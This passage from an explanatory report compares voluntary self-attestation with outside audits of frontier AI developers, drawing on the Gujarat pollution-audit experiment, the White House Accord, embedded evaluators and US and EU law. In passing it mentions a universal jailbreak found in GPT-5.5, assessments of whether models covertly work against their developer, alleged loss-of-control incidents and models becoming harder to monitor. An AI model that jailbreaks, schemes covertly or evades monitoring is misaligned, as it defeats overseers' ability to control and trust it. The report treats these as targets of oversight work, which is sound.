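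- Access to evidence. The auditor should take test logs and release dates from the systems that recorded them, since a folder that Larkfield prepared for the visit may leave things out.
- A sampling method. An auditor can rarely read everything, so someone has to decide which records to examine.
- A conclusion at a stated level of assurance. "We found no late tests among the ten releases we examined" is a much weaker conclusion than "Larkfield tested every model on time."
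- Freedom to report bad news. An auditor that would lose its biggest client by reporting a late test may decide that two weeks is close enough.

Whether an audit catches a late test depends partly on how many releases it samples and who picks them. Say Larkfield made 40 releases in a year, counting updates, and tested four of them late. If the auditor picks ten at random, there is a 70% chance that the sample includes at least one of the four. Picking 20 raises that to 95%. If Larkfield picks the ten, the chance may be zero, because it can leave out all four.

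### Testing the model and testing the company

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies so far has consisted of model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. An auditor of controls instead examines the company to find out whether its safeguards and procedures work.

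Testing a model and auditing a company's procedures can't replace each other. Good results for one model don't show that the company follows its procedures, and a company that follows its procedures perfectly could still release a dangerous model if the tests they require are poor.

The tests an audit relies on may well be poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure test results are informative much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together.

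A case from April 2026 shows how the two kinds of check could complement each other. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI claimed that it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix through its own external testing campaigns. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). More model testing would have settled whether it did, while an auditor of controls would have asked whether OpenAI requires retesting of the final version and whether anyone can delay a launch until that is done.

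### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their emissions on three visits.

The plants hired and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for work that cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit.

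In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
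3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors.

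Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without being suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system were false passes, which showed a plant within the limit when it was over. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is how many times more probable a pass is if the plant complies than if it doesn't.

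| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |
| Belief in compliance after a pass, starting from 50% | 61% | 88% |

The last three rows assume that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. If they sometimes did, both sets of audits were less informative than the table suggests. Even under that assumption, a pass under the old rules was only slightly stronger evidence than the unchecked attestation in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 1.09, because the nominally independent auditors missed most violations.

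Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly through cleaner wastewater. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst violators. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten in the sample had lost its water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

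### What an AI scheme could copy

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped by itself. But they also argue that the parts depend on each other, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from Larkfield and expects to lose three years of work if it reports that a test was late. A lenient report is worth $900,000 to the auditor. If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the lenient report, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $4.5 million to deter leniency. Under random assignment and central payment, leniency earns the auditor nothing, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. Larkfield could still offer a bribe, but back-checks make accepting it riskier.

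Back-checks would probably be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the first evaluator's tests without notice. This would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and its safeguards, whereas a factory's emissions vary from week to week.

Companies could also pay for audits through a central pool that an outside body manages, with fees high enough to cover the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), calls for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs.

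Assigning auditors at random is harder, because few organisations can examine a frontier developer. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. An AI scheme might have to draw from a shortlist of three or four, but even a draw that small would stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest to copy. The engineering colleges could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its developer, and nobody has a correct answer to score them against.

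An AI scheme would also need someone to act on the reports. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when auditors began reporting honestly, presumably because the regulator could shut the plants down.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes none of these protections. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The document is two pages long, including the signature page.

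The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits.

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
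2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

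The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to them whether or not a law requires it.

The third layer is better targeted than most earlier promises of outside scrutiny because it covers the company's controls as well as its models. Its weakness is the phrase "as intended". If Larkfield designs its monitoring to catch half of all hacking attempts, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended.

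The text leaves most of the other practical questions open too.

| Question | What the Accord provides |
| --- | --- |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | None yet; the companies will meet to develop standards |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, with no required qualifications or definition of independence |
| Who sees the report? | The board committee; the company has no duty to publish it |
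| How often does the company repeat the audit? | No interval, and no date for renewing the commitment itself |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The committee ensures a fix; no deadline and no duty to delay a release |

Some of these omissions are understandable in a one-page text. The most serious one for outsiders is that the text creates no duty to publish. This can turn an audit back into a self-attestation, because outsiders cannot check a company's claim that its auditor found its controls effective. The National Law Review, a legal news site, observes that the public may have to rely on what the companies say about whether they passed.

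#### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as a significant step, because several layers of audit and review should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules for AI could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them would stay useful for longer. It also argues that the board committee is useful, since managers under pressure to launch may not want to dwell on an unresolved risk. It treats the Accord mainly as a possible model for later law, and accepts that a company currently faces no legal consequence for ignoring it.

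Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope or have helped design the controls it is reviewing. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent review of the assessors' work, and reports that state what the assessor left out. Her firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules.

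*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Its writer is an auditor with an interest in keeping out cheaper competitors. But audit prices in Gujarat support the argument, because auditors there undercut one another when nobody checked their work.

Most public information about outside access so far concerns two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised on their own to let evaluators work inside their companies.

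### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

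#### Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

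Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

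Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture may still do good work, but an unfavourable report could damage a partnership worth far more to it than the audit fee.

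#### OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California had sued the company that week, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the Accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
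| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
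| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The assessors can see material that outside testers rarely get, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The assessment still depends partly on attestation, because one clause bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Such a refusal is worth taking seriously, since OpenAI would have less reason to refuse to attest to a harmless fact, unless the fact was commercially sensitive.

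NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, noting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can't use the company's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more. The three researchers may hold a grudge, but they worked closely on an earlier outside investigation and know how OpenAI handles such requests.

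Zvi still welcomes the programme, since the assessors are credible and the questions are worth answering. The more important criticism is that none of the four engagements is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could go perfectly without settling a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards required by its own framework. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an audit, because METR can publish findings on the company's practices.

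The six-person team is also very small for the task. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and have to choose which to leave unread. Their findings could be excellent on what they have time to examine, but may not hold for the rest of the company.

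### Grading how much an audit proves

The phrase "independently assessed" could describe Transluce's six-week assessment or METR's, which had much wider access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which of four AI Assurance Levels their work reaches, so readers can tell a limited review from a deep one.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mostly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
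| 2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe how much the auditor had to trust the company. Level 1 reports on an excellent developer and a dishonest one might look alike, because each auditor worked largely from what the company provided.

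As described so far, OpenAI's pilots seem closest to level 1, although the access to unreleased models and training records goes beyond ordinary testing. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is more like level 2. Neither could rule out deliberate deception by the company, and no audit currently available to frontier developers could either.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who now do this kind of work, so it isn't a disinterested view of how much auditing the world needs. But it states plainly what auditors can't yet do. It also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it could run the back-checks that made such a difference in Gujarat.

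### What limits even a good auditor

An auditor can only check a company against an existing standard. The obvious candidates are the companies' own safety frameworks, but much of their wording is too flexible for even an auditor to identify a breach. The auditor might still usefully report that a promise was too vague to check.

Professional bodies have begun to offer something more definite. Desai describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI. It combines an established review of a company's internal controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But the scheme covers only agents, so an auditor would need other guidance to assess a frontier developer's training runs or its decisions about when to launch.

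Qualified people are also scarce. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and is looking into Anthropic's incidents. This leaves few others to check METR's work, and a developer that fell out with METR would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. Audits also require expertise in how models behave and in how to examine a company's records, and few people have both.

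An assessor's independence can be fragile in such a small field. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the idea down, but an assessor that might want such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses.

Confidentiality causes problems even when both sides act in good faith. Reuters reports that companies can regard information relevant to a model's risks as crucial intellectual property. An outsider may therefore read that a safeguard is adequate but not why. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict agreements. The board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a shorter version. METR's right to contest redactions publicly is a good addition, because it gives readers some idea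 of how much is missing.

Finally, audit findings go out of date as attestations do, and in AI this can happen within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, new reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. If an auditor finds in March that Larkfield's head of safety can stop a launch, that will probably still be true in June, but by then Larkfield may have replaced the model the auditor tested.

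## How do voluntary attestations compare with audits required by law?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit their embedded evaluators, and either company could end the arrangement. A law requiring audits would remove that choice. But voluntary statements have some legal force in the United States, so a company can face a penalty for a false attestation even if the code it signed contains no penalties.

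### When a voluntary statement becomes binding

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, though it does not prescribe how the developer should test its models. Before 2026, Larkfield, the invented developer, could break its promise to test each new model before release and face mainly criticism. If Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply, breaking that promise now violates state law.

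In California, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its own framework, not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident, or making a prohibited false statement (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). The state's attorney general enforces the penalty.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer has complied with its framework. It also prohibits such statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and how the developer manages it, whichever document the statement refers to. So if Larkfield falsely claimed to have kept its Seoul promise to test for biological weapons risks, it could violate SB 53, even though the Seoul text is not law. A false claim about watermarking images probably would not violate the law, because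 a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

Legislators softened these rules before passing them. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith.

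That exemption protects a company's statements but not its conduct. If Larkfield's head of safety studies the test records, misreads an ambiguous clause and declares that the company complied, Larkfield may owe no penalty for the declaration but could still owe one for the test it missed. An officer who signs without opening the records has a weaker defence, because the statement must be reasonable as well as sincere. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's denial could likewise qualify as a good-faith reading of its framework even if a court later found that the company had broken the framework.

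More generally, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC applies it to claims and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Section 5 has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it also covers small developers. But a first case often ends with an order to stop and no fine, as the early Safe Harbor cases did. Section 5 is also poorly suited to a statement that only a board committee reads, as can happen under the White House Accord. Securities law separately prohibits material misstatements to investors.

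Legislators can also give a legal benefit to developers that sign voluntarily. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a clause that let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy a state duty by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

### What the courts have not settled

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided what counts as breaking a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues describe the question as legally unclear, and the vague wording of many frameworks makes it harder to answer.

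Nobody knows how courts will count violations either. If Larkfield tests four models late, California might treat that as one broken promise, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as four, with a maximum of $4 million. Even $4 million is small for a developer that earns billions of dollars a year, particularly if it expects to avoid the penalty.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually produce some answers, but the two sides could settle, or the court could decide the case without interpreting a framework.

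### Illinois requires a yearly audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York require developers to publish frameworks but don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. It compares this with the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

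The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

#### What the auditor checks

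The statute limits the audit to the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. That section repeats SB 53's main duties on frameworks, model reports and internal use, and its ban on materially false or misleading statements.

The ban means the auditor must also consider the company's self-attestations. Suppose Larkfield declares in December that it tested every model on time, and its auditor finds a test dated two weeks after release. The auditor should report the late test and also ask whether the declaration was misleading. No other scheme described so far has an outsider regularly check whether a company's declarations are misleading.

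Safety incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit only has to cover it where the framework contains promises about incidents.

The company still writes the main standard. Its framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use, but it only has to describe the company's approach to each. Larkfield could weaken its testing promise every year and still pass every audit, as long as it published a justification each time. An auditor could object if Larkfield made a material change without publishing and justifying it, which would at least discourage silent revisions.

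The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The Act doesn't define either term. One late test out of four could be a material deviation even if the company substantially complied, so readers will need to read the described deviations as well as the overall conclusion.

#### Who picks the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have shown competence to do the audit, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

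These rules would exclude an auditor that owns shares in Larkfield. It is less clear whether they would exclude a consultancy with a joint business venture like the one between Accenture and Anthropic, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The rules also don't remove the simplest pressure on an auditor, which is the fear that Larkfield will hire someone else next year.

Gujarat's old audits were also compulsory, and auditors there passed most violations even though the state required certification and rotation, which Illinois does not. Illinois's main advantage over the old Gujarat system is that readers will see the lead auditor's signature, the names of the audit team, the method, and the kinds of information they reviewed, unless the company can justify redacting them. An auditor that misses an obvious breach could therefore damage its reputation if someone later discovers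 it.

The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of leaks, but they may leave the auditor with few records that a second auditor could later use to check its work.

#### What becomes public, and what a breach costs

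Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

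The state's access may also be limited, because the Act lets the developer apply the same redactions when officials request the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might still obtain it.

False statements, breaches of a framework, missing documents and missing audits each carry a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the state counted Larkfield's four late tests separately, the maximum would be $10 million. The penalty for skipping an audit may also be too low. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a company would save money by skipping the first one and paying the penalty, unless bad publicity cost it more than it saved.

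An unfavourable audit report carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the attorney general evidence of a breach. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, whereas California allows certain employees to sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois does require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel to employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents, so these employees might report a problem that an auditor misses. They must receive monthly updates on what the company is doing about their reports, and they can also call a state hotline.

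#### How companies influenced the law

According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes were probably necessary, since an audit with unclear contents would be easy to dispute. But they also show that a company facing audits can help decide how those audits work.

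A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires independent audits and meets several other tests of equivalence. The Accord does not seem to qualify, because it is voluntary and does not require companies to report incidents to the government.

### California leaves the audit optional

California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

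The first, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise. A state agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028 and develop procedures for suspending organisations that mislead it or have serious conflicts of interest. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

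Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers more in return, through two proposals that were later dropped. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate from an approved private body would have given a developer immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. The version discussed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced standards for audits.

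Under the final law, if someone sues a developer over harm, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives Larkfield only a modest reason to pay for an audit. Immunity would have given it a much stronger reason, but dropping immunity was probably wise because it would also have given Larkfield a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The law may now attract few developers, though.

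The verification organisations must report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance. They don't have to report what they found at any particular company, so these reports will help readers judge auditors more than developers.

The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them for enforcement.

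Registered auditors must avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the rule would also have banned them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final rule has no such ban, so an auditor could begin discussing a job with a company soon after finishing a favourable report on it, unless another rule prevented it.

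California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the registry under an earlier version of the bill. If 20 auditors had to cover that entirely through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which Accenture could afford more easily than a small nonprofit. The final version may cost less, and the state may cover part of the cost.

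Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and a year before the deadline for California's registry. Developers hiring the first auditors under the Illinois law will therefore probably have no California designation or registration to rely on.

### The EU can investigate what companies declare

The EU gives a public authority more power but leaves most of the initial reporting to developers. Under the AI Act, a company calculates the computing power it used in training and notifies the European Commission if that brings its model under the rules on systemic risk. It then assesses the risks and documents its safeguards. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit.

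Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from these developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to change, restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information.

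A reply to the Commission is still the company's own account, but it is better evidence than a press release because lying is riskier. For a developer with revenues of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. If a false answer had a 10% chance of drawing the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $60 million, compared with $100,000 under California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission would probably impose less than its maximum, but even a tenth of it would far exceed California's limit.

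#### The first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Before August, he found the AI Office very cooperative. Its questions now suggest that it expects companies to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties.

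The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels could matter as much as the requests. An official who reads only Larkfield's polished reply has little reason to doubt it, but one who has also heard from an employee about the October launch knows which test report to demand.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. According to Uuk, it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a company may not know what its models are doing. Its self-attestation can then be wrong even when the company is honest, and a penalty for lying doesn't prevent that.

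#### The letter asking for verification

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote that month's open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want more capacity to verify what developers declare. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market.

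According to Uuk, the letter singles out claims about computing power and evaluation results. Claims about computing power determine whether the strictest rules apply. If a developer understated its training compute by half, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations would be reported at 0.8 × 10^25, below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, but it would first have to notice the model.

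To check an evaluation result, someone has to obtain the right version of the model, with the right tools and safeguards, and run the tests again. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work, but one adviser can't do it alone. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a general-purpose AI developer or published its own evaluation of a model, so it is too early to know how often it will check whether a company's declaration is true.

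### The four approaches side by side

| | Self-attestation | Audits under the Accord | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The company's reading of a code or its own framework | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | The AI Act's duties, met through the Code or other adequate means | One section of the Act, including the company's own framework |
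| Who checks | Nobody | An auditor the company hires | The AI Office, if it decides to investigate | An auditor the company hires, within limits on conflicts of interest |
| Frequency | Set by the code, or by the company | No stated interval | Yearly framework assessment by signatories; official checks at any time | Every year |
| Publication | Usually up to the company | Reports go to a board committee | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
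| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation for some false statements in California | None in the Accord itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only Illinois combines a regular outside check with a published report. The EU has much larger fines and a checker that developers neither choose nor pay, but an individual developer may go years without a thorough inspection, or never have one.

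### What a legal duty adds

A compulsory audit covers companies that would never volunteer for one. Meta could refuse to sign the EU Code, but it can't opt out of the Illinois law if it meets the thresholds for revenue and computing power.

Suppose six of ten large developers keep their commitments and four don't. If audits are optional, five of the six compliant developers might choose one, along with one of the other four. An audit with a 70% chance of finding a breach would then catch 0.7 breaching companies on average. If the law required all ten to undergo the same audit, it would catch 2.8 on average. Declining an optional audit would be some evidence of a breach, since three of the four companies that declined would be in breach, but outsiders couldn't tell which three.

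The legal definitions also leave some developers out. A new company with a very capable model and little revenue does not need an audit in Illinois, and neither does a rich company whose training run stays just below the computing threshold. The six companies that signed the Accord are large and well known, so the two schemes may cover many of the same companies at first.

The other main benefit of audits is that they make false claims riskier. If an audit raises the chance of discovering a false statement from 10% to 70%, and discovery always brings a $1 million fine, the expected fine rises from $100,000 to $700,000. That is still far too little to deter a company that expects to make $50 million by launching on time. The published report may matter more than the fine, because customers and investors can react to it.

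Evidence from other industries supports legally required audits only under certain conditions. In Gujarat, the audit mandate worked much better once plants no longer chose and paid their own auditors and someone checked the auditors' pollution readings. Short and Toffel's research on environmental self-policing also favours regular scrutiny, but by government inspectors, who more closely resemble the EU's AI Office than an auditor hired by Larkfield.

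### What a legal duty can get wrong

Opponents of compulsory audits worry that they will lock in weak standards, because a law takes months or years to amend and companies may do little beyond what the auditor checks. Evidence from the US chemical industry gives this worry some support. Compulsory certification of management systems there had no measurable average effect on emissions or accidents, even though auditors visited regularly.

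Illinois largely avoids fixing technical requirements in law by letting each company update its own framework. This creates the opposite problem, because a company can lower its standard before an audit. The platforms' cuts to their disinformation commitments before audits began suggest that this is a real danger, although politics may explain some of those cuts. A penalty for breaking a specific promise can also encourage a developer to write a vaguer one. A minimum standard that a public body reviews regularly would help with both problems. California's agency must review its criteria for auditors, but the final law sets no minimum safety standard for developers.

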